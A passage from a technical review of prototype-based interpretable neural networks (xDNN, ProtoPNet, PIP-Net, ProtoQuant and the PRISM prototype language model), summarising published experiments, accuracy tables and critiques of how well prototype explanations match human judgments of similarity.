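The sign ~ means "is similar to" and stands for a degree between 0 and 1, and OR takes the largest degree. A single rule can't determine the label because it has no cut-off for similarity. A road at dusk resembles both daylight and night photographs to some degree, and xDNN picks the label whose rule reaches the higher value. Explaining why it chose "daylight" therefore also requires the best match from every other class.

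### Road scenes, objects and lung scans

The main test used iROADS, a set of 4,656 frames recorded from moving vehicles. The task was to tell apart seven conditions: daylight, night, rainy day, rainy night, snow, sun glare and tunnel.

| Method | Accuracy | Training time | Size of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| xDNN | 99.59% | 4.32 seconds | 27 merged clouds |
| VGG-16 | 99.51% | 836.28 seconds | Not reported |
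| Deep rule-based classifier (the group's earlier method) | 99.02% | 2.95 seconds | 521 prototypes |
| Nearest-neighbour rule | 93.49% | 4.43 seconds | 4,656 images |

The lead over VGG-16 is 0.08 percentage points, or about four images if each image was tested once. That is too small to show that xDNN is more accurate, but it does show that using prototypes reduced accuracy little or not at all on this task. The split between training and test images is also unclear, because the preprint reports 80 to 20 and the journal version reports 90 to 10, with identical results. If neighbouring frames from the same drive were in both the training and test sets, the task was easier than it sounds.

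xDNN scored six points higher than the nearest-neighbour method, which is odd because xDNN also classifies by the nearest stored example. The preprint takes the figures for the other methods from an earlier paper by the group, so those methods may have used different features.

The numbers 27 and 521 are also not directly comparable, because 27 counts clouds after merging and 521 counts prototypes before merging. Merging removes boundaries inside a class without changing any decision, so it shortens the description without reducing the computation. The similarity formula also applies to single prototypes, and an irregularly shaped merged cloud may need several photographs to represent it.

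A harder test used Caltech-256, which has 30,607 images in 257 categories, including one for background. xDNN got 75.41% right, compared with 75.14% for ResNet-101 and 73.2% for VGG-16. It produced 721 merged clouds, about three per category. The preprint's abstract calls this accuracy a world record. The journal version drops the phrase from its abstract and restricts the comparison to networks trained without image augmentation, extra labels or context.

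The group's papers report different results for xDNN on the smaller Caltech-101 collection. *Towards Deep Machine Reasoning* reports 90.62% for xDNN and 94.31% for its successor. The journal version of the xDNN paper, which came later, reports 94.31% for xDNN itself, and both papers give the same figures for several competing methods. Until somebody explains the change, the lower figure is safer to rely on.

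Angelov and Soares also trained xDNN on CT scans of lungs to detect COVID-19. It was right in 88.6% of cases, compared with 84.7% for an ordinary deep network. It found 88.6% of the infected patients, while the network found 76.2%, but more of its positive results were wrong (10.3%, against 3.0% for the network). The rule for infection contained 33 scans, about one for every eight positive scans in the collection, and a radiologist could look through them in a few minutes.

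### What the rules explain

Angelov and Soares prefer built-in explanations to post hoc ones, partly because it is easy to construct convincing post hoc explanations of the same classification that contradict each other. In xDNN, the comparison with the prototypes produces the label, so the last step has only one explanation. They consider this important where mistakes have serious consequences, such as when investigators need to know why a car acted as it did before an accident.

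"Towards Explainable Deep Neural Networks (xDNN)" also objects to conventional networks because their hundreds of millions of abstract weights have no connection to the physical problem. The same objection applies to xDNN, because the roughly 138 million weights of its VGG-16 backbone determine the 4,096 numbers used to judge which images are near. The paper leaves these weights out when it counts xDNN's parameters as "strictly speaking, zero" on the grounds that its means and variances come directly from the data. When xDNN labels a frame "snow" because it lies close to a stored snow scene, a user can see both pictures and check that no other prototype is closer. But the user cannot tell whether the match came from the snow, the grey sky or the bonnet of the same car, whereas ProtoPNet would at least mark a region.

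The group acknowledged this gap in later work. *An Interpretable Deep Semantic Segmentation Method for Earth Observation* (2022), which describes a related method for mapping floods, criticises an approach that looks for prototypes only in latent space, saying this greatly reduces interpretability. That method therefore also finds the average raw measurements that correspond to each prototype and puts them into the IF-THEN rules. This helps with satellite data, where a single measurement can mean something by itself. It would help less with photographs of roads, because the brightness of one pixel explains very little.

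Le and colleagues point out that interpretability depends on how designers constrain, ground and validate the prototypes. xDNN grounds its prototypes in real images, although they drift toward averages. Its validation is weaker. Angelov and Soares call the approach clearly understandable to users, but their experiments measured accuracy and speed rather than understanding.

### Successors and a test of the density rule

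*Towards Deep Machine Reasoning* appeared within months of the preprint. It replaces the single comparison across all classes with a sequence of pairwise comparisons and balances the classes by adding artificial data around the prototypes. Accuracy on Caltech-256 rose to 77.54%. However, the added prototypes are lists of numbers with no corresponding image to show a user.

The fullest test of xDNN's selection rule also comes from Lancaster. *Towards interpretable-by-design deep learning algorithms* (2023), by Angelov, Kangin and Zhang, puts the rule into a general framework called IDEAL. The journal version is *IDEAL* (2025). The framework separates the backbone from the choice of prototypes, so the researchers could test how much each contributes. They compared xDNN's rule with random selection and with k-means, a standard method that divides data into groups and uses each group's average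 as its prototype. The results below are for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 102 to 120 prototypes in total. Fine-tuning means further gradient training of the backbone on the new task.

| Backbone | Random images | xDNN's rule | k-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, not fine-tuned | 50.1% | 70.0% | 74.5% |
| VGG-16, fine-tuned | 87.5% | 91.4% | 92.2% |
| ResNet-50, not fine-tuned | 65.6% | 81.4% | 84.1% |
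| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | 94.9% | 95.3% | 94.9% |

When the backbone stays fixed, xDNN's rule is far better than picking prototypes at random and slightly worse than k-means, whose prototypes are averages rather than real images. After fine-tuning, the choice of prototypes matters much less. Angelov and colleagues explain that fine-tuning moves images of the same class so close together that almost any of them will serve as a prototype. VGG-16 was an exception on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. With about 1,000 prototypes, the fine-tuned network reached 72.6% with xDNN's rule and 53.8% with random images.

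The reported training times may also leave out fine-tuning. The original papers describe the backbone only as pre-trained, but Angelov and colleagues write that xDNN used a backbone fine-tuned on the target data, because weak networks such as VGG-16 needed it. If the backbone for the road scenes was also fine-tuned, the 4.32 seconds exclude the longest part of the training. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning VGG-16 took 40,810 seconds, more than 11 hours, and the prototype stage took another 123 seconds.

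Newer backbones make it easier to skip fine-tuning. With a vision transformer, a more recent type of image network pre-trained on a much larger collection, xDNN's rule reached 93.6% on CIFAR-10 with 112 prototypes and no fine-tuning. The fine-tuned transformer without prototypes reached 98.5%. A fixed backbone also lets new classes be added later without disturbing the old ones. Using k-means prototypes, Angelov and colleagues added the classes of CIFAR-100 ten at a time and ended with 82.2% accuracy, compared with 65.9% for the best earlier method they cite. With the older ResNet-50 backbone, the same procedure reached 64.2%, so most of the advantage came from the backbone.

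They also tested what happens when the training data contain a misleading clue, using photographs of five bird species with coloured squares painted onto the training images of three. The prototypes were the real images nearest to the k-means averages. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine missed birds and false identifications into one number, with 100 as the best.

| Backbone | Squares added: fixed / fine-tuned | Original photographs: fixed / fine-tuned |
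|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 82.9 / 74.0 | 88.6 / 92.8 |
| VGG-16 | 64.1 / 71.0 | 72.1 / 78.9 |

Fine-tuning the transformer helped on clean photographs but hurt when the squares were present, which suggests that the backbone had learned to rely on the squares. With VGG-16, fine-tuning helped in both cases. In one example, the fine-tuned transformer mistook a black-footed albatross for a sooty albatross, a species without squares, and the three nearest prototypes were all sooty albatrosses. These prototypes show a user which species the model confused, but not that a missing square was the likely cause.

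Angelov and colleagues say that IDEAL does not aim to explain the latent space, and they call the "non-interpretable similarity metrics" of prototype models an open problem. They also warn that showing prototypes to users means showing them training data, which may be unethical or illegal when the data are medical, as the lung scans are.

*Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training* (2024) presents KMEx, another method for turning a finished network into a prototype model. It uses k-means and does not retrain the network. The Lancaster University group's project page, *eXplainable Deep Neural Networks (xDNN)*, describes a second use of xDNN, in which its IF-THEN rules approximate a model trained by reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error from rewards. In that role, xDNN is a surrogate, like TREPAN's trees.

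## Do the matched parts look alike to people?

ProtoPNet and xDNN explain a decision by showing the user two pictures that the model found similar. Since 2021, several research groups have tested whether closeness in latent space matches the similarity people see, and others have redesigned the networks to improve the match.

### A condition with two directions

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) state in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that for ProtoPNet's explanations to work, the network must rate two patches as similar if and only if a person finds them similar.

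They justify this by comparing the network with a person. When one birdwatcher tells another that two birds' heads look alike, the remark is useful only if both see the likeness for the same reasons. If the network measures similarity differently from the user, the user would have to interpret the latent space itself, which nobody can do.

A single counterexample in either direction violates the condition, and no real network is likely to satisfy it for every pair of patches. A more useful question is how often and when the two kinds of similarity differ.

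### A head on a stomach

Hoffmann and colleagues first looked for patches that the network finds similar and people do not. They trained three ProtoPNets on the usual bird collection and took photographs that the networks classified correctly. For each photograph, they picked a prototype that matched in a sensible place, such as a prototype of a head that matched the bird's head. An algorithm then changed the pixels slightly so that the prototype would match somewhere else, such as the stomach. It looked for the noise η that maximises

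$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{z\in T}s(z,p)-\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{z\in O}s(z,p)\qquad\text{with every }|\eta_i|\le \tfrac{8}{255}$$

Here *p* is the prototype, *s* is the similarity score, *O* is the set of patches the prototype originally matched, and *T* is the set it should match instead. The limit stops any pixel value from changing by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is too little for a person to notice.

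Altering the photographs worked. In one example, the head prototype matched the stomach with a higher score than it had matched the real head. The networks still classified the altered photographs correctly, so a user who checked only the labels would not have noticed the problem.

To measure how often this happens, Hoffmann and colleagues tried it on 200 correctly classified test photographs. For each photograph, they took the five best-matching prototypes and counted the attempt as a success if the noise moved at least one of them. They also tested a standard defence, adversarial training, which adds harmful noise to the training images so the network learns to withstand it.

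| Backbone | Training | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Photographs where noise moved a prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard | 75.8% | 99.5% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 56.3% | 34.0% |
| ResNet-34 | Standard | 79.6% | 93.0% |
| ResNet-34 | Adversarial | 58.8% | 27.0% |

The defence prevented about two thirds of the successes but cost about 20 percentage points of accuracy, which is too much for most uses.

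This noise has to be computed deliberately, with a method that needs white-box access. Hoffmann and colleagues also attacked the labels with noise of the same size, and the accuracy of both standard networks fell to zero. Neural networks in general are vulnerable to such attacks, and the experiment shows that adding prototypes does not change that. It also shows that the explanation can become absurd while the label stays right.

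### A clue that nobody can see

The second experiment used a flaw that does occur in practice. JPEG compression makes image files smaller by discarding detail, and it leaves faint traces that people barely notice. Hoffmann and colleagues chose 100 of the 200 bird species at random and heavily compressed the training photographs of those species. A similar difference between species could arise if a researcher collected some species' photographs from a different source.

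They then took a compressed test photograph of one of these species, noted the best-matching prototype, and gave the network the uncompressed original. A person can hardly tell the two versions apart, but in the published examples that prototype's similarity score fell sharply. The ranking of the best-matching prototypes also changed, so the scores did not all shrink in proportion.

Those examples were selected, but the accuracy figures cover the whole test set:

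| Backbone | Test photographs compressed as in training | All test photographs uncompressed | All uncompressed, after training with random compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% | 77.7% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% | 76.3% |

The networks had learned to use the compression traces as a clue. They were more accurate with the traces than the same backbones trained on normal photographs, probably because the traces ruled out half of the species. Accuracy fell sharply without the traces. If accuracy stayed the same for the species whose photographs had never been compressed, it must have fallen to between 9% and 18% for the others.

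Nothing in the explanations showed this. A smudge from a scanner would at least be visible in the picture of a prototype, but compression traces are not. The user sees a bird's head matched with another bird's head and concludes that the head determined the result. This is more worrying than the example of the head on the stomach, because it can happen without anyone attacking the network.

Hoffmann and colleagues compressed each training photograph with a probability of 50%, whatever its species, so that compression traces no longer indicated the label. The similarity scores became much steadier, though not completely stable. Accuracy on uncompressed photographs changed little, by between +0.6 and −1.9 percentage points compared with normal training. However, this remedy only works for a clue that the designer already suspects.

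### Where the box points

ProtoPNet's explanations also depend on the box that marks where a prototype matched. The software draws this box around the highest 5% of values in an enlarged, smoothed grid of similarity scores. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2024), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, argue that the box is misleading because the score depends on a much larger area.

The receptive field of a grid cell, the area of the photograph it depends on, grows with every convolutional layer. If each layer uses 3 by 3 neighbourhoods of the layer below, a unit in the first layer depends on 3 by 3 pixels, one in the second on 5 by 5, and one in the third on 7 by 7. Layers that shrink the image make the area grow faster. In most of the backbones used for ProtoPNet and its successors, the average receptive field covers the whole photograph. The smallest average, in VGG-19, is about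 70% of it. So when an explanation matches one bird's head with another's, the numbers being compared may also depend on the tail and the branch.

The enlargement also assumes that the top left cell of the grid describes the top left of the photograph, which the architecture does not guarantee. If a network swapped the rows and columns of its grid internally, its predictions would stay the same, because ProtoPNet uses only each prototype's highest score, but the boxes would appear in the wrong places.

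A receptive field contains every pixel that might affect a similarity score, but the pixels near its centre may matter most. Carmichael and colleagues therefore tested the heat maps directly. They started with an image of random noise and restored the photograph's pixels one at a time, beginning with those the heat map ranked highest, until the score returned to its original value. If a heat map ranks the pixels well, only a few need to be restored.

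They also built PixPNet, a repaired network that cuts the backbone off at an earlier layer, where receptive fields are smaller. An algorithm computes the exact receptive field of each cell, and the heat map colours that whole area. The last layer simply adds up the similarity scores of each species' own ten prototypes, so a full explanation of one species' score takes 10 numbers instead of 4,000.

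| Backbone of PixPNet | Average receptive field (share of photograph) | Accuracy | Pixels needed with PixPNet's heat map | Pixels needed with the enlarged grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13, cut early | 9.7% | 75.3% | 13.0% | 84.1% |
| VGG-16, cut later | 52.5% | 79.8% | 32.0% | 55.5% |
| VGG-19, cut later | 70.4% | 80.1% | 43.4% | 92.9% |

The first row is the clearest evidence against the usual heat map. Each score in that network depends on about a tenth of the photograph, yet when pixels were restored in the order the enlarged grid ranked them, the score didn't recover until 84% were back. The grid must have given very low ranks to some of the pixels that mattered.

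Carmichael and colleagues' results show a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy, although they write that PixPNet improves interpretability without sacrificing accuracy. The most accurate version reached 81.8%, but its average receptive field is 100% of the photograph, so it localises no better than the networks they criticise. Shrinking the field to a tenth of the photograph lowered accuracy by 6.4 points.

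They also found that the published code for ProtoPNet and its extensions guides training with accuracy on the test photographs instead of on a separate validation set. The accuracies reported in those papers are therefore probably a little too high.

### Birds recognised by car parts

Even when the box is in the right place, the picture of the prototype may be misleading. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, tested this with ProtoViT, a prototype network built on a vision transformer, which divides an image into small squares and processes them together. Each prototype consists of up to four such squares. The network compares each one with a square in the new image by cosine similarity and adds the results, so a perfect match scores 4.

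Baniecki and Biecek replaced the prototypes of bird classifiers with pieces of other photographs and measured accuracy on the same 200 species:

| Backbone | Prototypes from the training birds | Prototypes from other bird species | Prototypes from cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |

With the best backbone, a bird classifier whose prototypes all showed parts of cars lost only 1.5 percentage points of accuracy. One of these networks recognised a least auklet, a small seabird, mainly because it matched the bird's eye to a car headlight, with a similarity score of 3.23 out of 4. Another prototype seemed to match black wings with black car doors.

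High accuracy is not evidence that a prototype's picture is meaningful. The classifier uses the prototype's position in latent space, where a piece of a car can lie close enough to a piece of a bird to work as well in classification. With the best backbone, accuracy was the same whether the replacement pictures showed birds or cars.

Baniecki and Biecek conclude that prototype networks are inherently uninterpretable, which goes further than their experiment supports. They deliberately changed the prototypes, with full access to a model whose backbone had learned to tell birds apart in the usual way. In a normally trained ProtoViT, projection ties each prototype to a photograph of the right species. A user who sees car doors in an explanation will also realise that something is wrong. Prototypes from other bird species are more dangerous, because they would look plausible.

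Plausible pictures are a problem because people who expect a resemblance tend to find one. Baniecki and Biecek call this visual confirmation bias and point to HIVE, a large 2022 study in which people evaluated explanations from prototype networks and from Grad-CAM, a post hoc method that produces heat maps. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) cites HIVE and one other study as evidence that confirmation bias makes it hard for people to guess a model's prediction correctly. It concludes that such models are not yet reliable enough to help people make decisions.

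### PIP-Net: teaching the network what looks the same

PIP-Net (Patch-based Intuitive Prototypes Network) is the best-known attempt to solve these problems through design. Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, in *PIP-Net* (2023), trace the gap between human and machine similarity to the way earlier networks learn. Training pulls images with the same label toward the same prototypes, even when they share the label for different reasons. In their example, clip-art pictures show two children who are happy if the picture contains a sun or a dog. A network trained only on whether the children are happy may learn a single prototype for suns and dogs, because the labels never distinguish them.

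PIP-Net's backbone divides the photograph into a grid of 26 by 26 or 28 by 28 patches, much finer than ProtoPNet's. It gives each patch one number per prototype, rather than storing a list of numbers for each prototype. Softmax makes each patch's numbers add up to 1, so each patch's membership is split among the prototypes. A prototype's presence score is its highest value anywhere in the photograph, between 0 and 1. To see what a prototype stands for, a user looks at the ten training patches with the highest values for it.

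Training starts without any labels. The network receives two altered versions of each photograph, for instance with different colours, which a person would still recognise as the same picture. The alignment loss then requires each patch to belong to the same prototype in both versions:

$$L_A=-\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}\log\big(z'_{h,w}\cdot z''_{h,w}\big)$$

Here *H* and *W* are the height and width of the grid, and *z′* and *z″* are the patch's membership numbers in the two versions. The dot product multiplies the numbers prototype by prototype and adds the results. With only two prototypes, the loss for a single patch works out like this:

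| Memberships in one version | Memberships in the other | Dot product | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.18 | 1.71 |

The loss is zero only if both versions assign the patch entirely to the same prototype. It therefore penalises indecision as well as disagreement.

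The network could cheat by assigning every patch of every photograph to one prototype. A second loss prevents this:

$$L_T=-\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\log\Big(\tanh\Big(\sum_{b}p_{b,d}\Big)+\epsilon\Big)$$

*D* is the number of prototypes, *p<sub>b,d</sub>* is the presence score of prototype *d* in photograph *b*, and the inner sum runs over the batch of photographs the network processes together. The function tanh rises from 0 toward 1 as the sum grows. The penalty is large for a prototype that never appears in the batch, 0.27 for one whose presence scores add up to 1, and only 0.005 for one whose scores add up to 3. Each prototype has to appear somewhere, but how often it appears matters little, so a prototype for sky can be much more common than one for a red beak.

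After ten passes through the data, the network also learns from the labels. The last layer multiplies each presence score by a weight and adds up the results for each class. If two relevant prototypes have presence scores of 0.9 and 0.8 and weights of 3 and 2, the class scores 4.3. No weight can be negative, so a missing or unsuitable part never lowers a class's score. During training, a logarithm dampens large scores, which tends to reduce the weights of irrelevant prototypes. More than 99% of the weights end up at zero.

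The scoring sheet also allows the network to abstain, because every class scores close to zero when a photograph contains no relevant prototype. Nauta and colleagues trained PIP-Net on photographs of cats and dogs and set thresholds that accepted 95% of them. The same thresholds accepted 0.9% of car photographs and 12.9% of bird photographs.

The prototypes were tested for whether they stand for recognisable parts, using the bird collection's annotations, which mark the positions of beaks, wings and other parts. Each prototype's purity is the share of its ten best-matching patches that contain the same part.

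| Model | Accuracy on birds | Prototypes in the model | Prototypes used for one prediction | Purity on test photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 79.2% | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.46 |
| PIP-Net with ResNet-50 | 82.0% | 731 | 12 | 0.65 |
| PIP-Net with ConvNeXt | 84.3% | 495 | 10 | 0.93 |

When PIP-Net uses ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network than ResNet, as its backbone, a typical prediction involves 10 prototypes. Only about four support the predicted species, so a person can read the whole explanation in a minute. PIP-Net's prototypes scored 0.19 higher on purity than ProtoPNet's when both models used a ResNet backbone. Switching PIP-Net to ConvNeXt added another 0.28, more than half of the total improvement.

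The alignment loss also enforces only one direction of Hoffmann and colleagues' condition. It trains the network to match patches that people would see as the same, but doesn't stop it from matching patches that look different to people. If every sun and every dog belonged to the same prototype, the alignment loss would still be zero. The second loss makes such mixtures less likely, because the network has to use all its prototypes, but it doesn't rule them out.

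### Prototypes that still mix things up

Mixed prototypes do occur in PIP-Net. Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Interpretability*, show one that combines throats and heads of different colours. Their algorithm looks for such prototypes by checking whether a prototype's best-matching patches fall into separate groups in latent space. They asked 54 people, 18 for each of three image collections, to judge the ten most suspicious prototypes in each collection.

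| Collection | Prototypes judged inconsistent | Split prototypes judged more consistent | Agreement between users on how to sort the patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 91.7% | 88.3% | 89% |
| Cars | 86.1% | 84.2% | 87% |
| Cats and dogs | 70.6% | 80.4% | 50% |

The algorithm had picked PIP-Net's worst prototypes, so the high percentages in the first column don't apply to the model's prototypes in general. They show that people can recognise inconsistency and that the algorithm is good at finding it. The study would be more informative if the participants had also judged some ordinary prototypes, since people who expect inconsistency may see it where there is none.

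The suspicious bird prototypes had an average purity of 0.84, meaning the same part appeared in about eight of their ten best patches, but people judged nearly all of them inconsistent. Purity measures only how often the most common body part appears, so it doesn't capture differences in colour or pattern that people notice at once.

Michalski and colleagues also offer a repair called YoursProtoP. The user sorts a prototype's patches into two groups. The system then copies the prototype and trains the original on one group and the copy on the other, while the rest of the network stays fixed. When the algorithm sorted the patches instead of a user, the purity of the ten bird prototypes rose to 0.90 and the network's accuracy stayed at 84.3%. Users needed six to ten minutes for ten prototypes. The method works less well when a prototype mixes more than two things, which may be why users agreed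 so little about the cats and dogs.

### Comparisons and newer designs

Schlinge and colleagues compared ProtoPNet, PIP-Net and ProtoPool, which shares prototypes between classes, on 22 measures, using the same ResNet-50 backbone for each. PIP-Net performed best overall. It classified 74.0% of the birds correctly, compared with 70.2% for ProtoPNet and 67.3% for ProtoPool, and its prototypes were the least sensitive to small changes in brightness, colour and sharpness.

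But all three models did poorly when Schlinge and colleagues checked whether each prototype keeps to one part of the bird, and PIP-Net was only slightly better than the others. PIP-Net's original paper reported high purity, but purity covers only a prototype's ten best patches, while Schlinge and colleagues looked for matches throughout the test set. A prototype's ten best patches may all show beaks, and it may still respond to feet in photographs where no beak matches well. The comparison also put PIP-Net at a disadvantage, because all the models had to use a grid of 7 by 7 patches. All three models had accuracies well below those in their original papers.

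The same study tested a step that Chen and colleagues had recommended for removing background prototypes from ProtoPNet. The step removed about 108 of the 2,000 prototypes and lowered accuracy by a percentage point, but many background prototypes remained.

OPAL, the single-stage model of Carretero and colleagues, addresses a different fault, in which several prototypes of a class point to the same spot. Like PIP-Net, it makes the prototypes compete for each patch through softmax. Carretero and colleagues measured the overlap among a class's five prototypes on a scale from 0% (five different places) to 100% (a single place). On bird photographs, the competition reduced the overlap from 77.3%, or about two different places per photograph, to 1.7%. OPAL's accuracy was 85.6% on birds and 90.3% on cars, compared with 84.2% and 87.8% for an ordinary network with the same backbone.

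Prototypes that point to different places don't necessarily represent meaningful parts. When Carretero and colleagues gave each class ten prototypes instead of five, some of the extra ones ended up on the background. In the more direct test of whether each prototype stays on one annotated part, they report that OPAL came second among prototype models.

Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoQuant*, concentrate on stability. Their model leaves a pretrained backbone unchanged and learns a list of typical patch codes from its output, without using labels. These codes serve as the prototypes, and a scoring sheet like PIP-Net's turns their presence scores into a class. Janusz and colleagues used an existing benchmark that makes small changes to bird photographs and records how the prototypes respond:

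| Model | Change in prototype scores | Mismatch between the boxes before and after | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 24.0% | 76.4%, 68.2% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 31.8% | 80.8%, 76.0% |
| ProtoViT | 2.9% | 21.7% | 85.4%, 82.8% |
| ProtoQuant with ConvNeXt | 6.8% | 11.7% | 87.9%, 86.2% |
| ProtoQuant with a vision transformer | 0.07% | 20.3% | 85.2%, 84.9% |

The figures for ProtoPNet may be unreliable, because the paper lists five of the same six values for another model, which may be a copying error. ProtoQuant's accuracy hardly changed with either backbone. Janusz and colleagues attribute this partly to leaving the backbone unchanged, since it had already learned to ignore irrelevant details.

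In the last row, with the vision transformer, the prototype scores changed by less than a tenth of a percent, but the boxes that show where the prototypes matched still shifted by about as much as ProtoViT's. Janusz and colleagues attribute this shift to the current methods of drawing the boxes, the part of the explanation that Carmichael and colleagues had found unreliable.

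## A language model that predicts through prototypes

A prototype image classifier chooses among a few hundred classes at most and makes one decision per photograph. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) and makes a new choice for every token it writes. Earlier prototype models for text avoided this difficulty by sorting texts into a few categories. For example, a model might label a film review positive because it is close to a stored positive review. In *Proto-lm*, Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2023) proposed a way to build prototypes into large language models. They argued that post hoc methods concentrate on low-level features and explain little about longer units of text.

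Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe PRISM (Prototypes for Interpretable Sequence Modeling), a language model that uses prototypes to predict the next token, in *Prototype Language Models*. They work at Harvard University and Guide Labs, which develops interpretable language models. Their main aim is training-data attribution, which means finding the training texts that made an output likely.

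### Why the image design is too large

ProtoPNet's last layer has a weight for every pair of prototype and class, or 400,000 weights for the birds. In *PRISM*, an earlier post about the language model, Ley and Adebayo (2025) calculated that the same layer for text, with 2,000 prototypes and 50,000 tokens, would need 100 million weights, nearly as many as their smallest model has in total. When they tried this design on TinyStories, a collection of simple short stories, training took up to three times as long to reach the same quality.

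PRISM avoids this by placing the prototypes one step earlier. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, turns the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state. Its output layer multiplies the hidden state by a table of weights, *W*, with one row per token in the vocabulary, to give each token a score. PRISM's prototypes are lists of the same length as the hidden state, so the same table can turn them into token scores too. With lists of about 500 numbers, 2,000 prototypes add one million weights instead of 100 million.

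### From the hidden state to token scores

PRISM computes the cosine similarity between the hidden state *z* and every prototype, sets negative values to zero and keeps only the highest few. The main TinyStories model keeps 16 per token and the largest models keep 32. Each remaining similarity is the prototype's activation, *a*. PRISM multiplies the active prototypes by their activations and adds them up, which roughly rebuilds the hidden state. The residual, *r*, is whatever the prototypes miss:

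$$\hat z=\sum_{i\ \text{active}} a_i\,p_i\qquad\qquad r=z-\hat z$$

Because the output layer only multiplies and adds, the token scores split in the same way:

$$Wz=Wr+\sum_{i\ \text{active}} a_i\,(Wp_i)$$

Here *Wp<sub>i</sub>* is a fixed list of scores that shows which tokens prototype *i* favours.

Suppose the hidden state had only two numbers, 4 and 3, and the active prototypes were (4, 0) and (0, 4). The cosine similarities are 0.8 and 0.6, so the prototypes rebuild the hidden state as (3.2, 2.4) and leave a residual of (0.8, 0.6). If the output layer's row for "glue" is (1, 0.5) and its row for "magic" is (−0.5, 1), the scores split like this:

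| Token | First prototype | Second prototype | Residual | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| glue | 3.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 5.5 |
| magic | −1.6 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Ley and Adebayo wanted explanations with only positive evidence, as in "this looks like that". The prototypes' activations are never negative, but an active prototype can still lower a token's score, as the first one does for "magic".

The formula also shows that splitting the scores does not change them. PRISM subtracts the rebuilt hidden state from the original to get the residual, then adds the residual back to the rebuilt state, so the output layer scores the same hidden state as in an ordinary transformer. Any other set of vectors would split the scores just as exactly. ProtoPNet, by contrast, could not compute any scores without its prototypes. PRISM's prototypes are therefore informative only if they account for most of the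 hidden state and resemble real training text, and both depend on how the model is trained.

### Four losses and no projection

PRISM's loss has four terms:

$$L=L_{\text{CE}}+\lambda_{\text{REC}}L_{\text{REC}}+\lambda_1R_1+\lambda_2R_2$$

*L*<sub>CE</sub> is the cross-entropy of the next-token predictions. *L*<sub>REC</sub> is the average squared length of the residual, so reducing it makes the prototypes account for more of the hidden state. The other two terms are

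$$R_1=-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\max_t a_{t,i}\qquad R_2=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_i a_{t,i}$$

where *K* is the number of prototypes and *T* the number of places in the current batch of text. These are the two clustering terms from Li and colleagues' digit network, with cosine similarity instead of squared distance. *R*<sub>1</sub> pulls the prototypes toward hidden states, and *R*<sub>2</sub> does the reverse.

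Ley and colleagues treat each prototype in PRISM as the centre of a cluster of similar contexts. They don't use a projection step, which would make each prototype equal to the hidden state at one place in the training text. A photograph of a sparrow has one correct label, but a sentence can usually continue in several ways, so a projected prototype would be tied to whichever token happened to follow at that place. To see what a prototype stands for, a user looks at the training passages that activate it most strongly.

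*R*<sub>1</sub> does the most to tie a prototype to real text. Ley and colleagues tested this link on TinyStories by finding the hidden state most similar to each prototype in a large sample of validation text and averaging the similarities. The average was 0.179 without the two clustering terms and 0.987 with them, while cross-entropy rose only from 1.2435 to 1.2513. In one story about a birthday cake, the strongest prototype behind the word "cake" favoured "tiger", "gorilla" and "child" without the clustering terms, and "cake", "pastry" and "cakes" with them.

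Adding prototypes to an already trained transformer worked less well. The average similarity was at most 0.473 across the methods, even though the model predicted tokens about as accurately. Getting prototypes close to real text seems to require training the backbone and the prototypes together.

A similarity of 0.987 means that the numbers nearly match, but people may not see the resemblance, as with birds' heads and stomachs. The evidence that people can see it is mainly examples, and Ley and colleagues write that they chose the prototypes in their main gallery partly because the favoured tokens visibly matched the training passages.

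### "Fixed with a little"

One TinyStories example is about a boy called Timmy, who learns that a broken thing "can be fixed with a little". PRISM gives high probabilities to "help", "bit", "glue", "love" and "patience" as the next word. Ley and colleagues examine four of the 16 active prototypes:

| Prototype | What it seems to represent | Words it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 605 | Set phrases | bit |
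| 76 | Practical action | help, work, fix |
| 884 | Less tangible ways to repair something | love, care, kindness, effort, creativity |
| 497 | Social support | help, love, patience |

The breakdown separates words that are likely for different reasons. "Bit" gets most of its score from the prototype for set phrases, because "a little bit" is a common expression, while "help" gets most of its score from the prototypes for practical action and social support. The words that prototype 884 supports fit its nearby training passages, which are about care and love, effort, and creativity.

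The published breakdown shows four named prototypes and combines the other 12 active ones with the residual in a single column. Like ProtoPNet's three rows for a woodpecker, the four are an excerpt from a longer list. Their names are also interpretations. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, writes a short name for each prototype based on its favoured tokens and nearby training passages. PRISM does not use these names to make its predictions.

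### What runs through the residual

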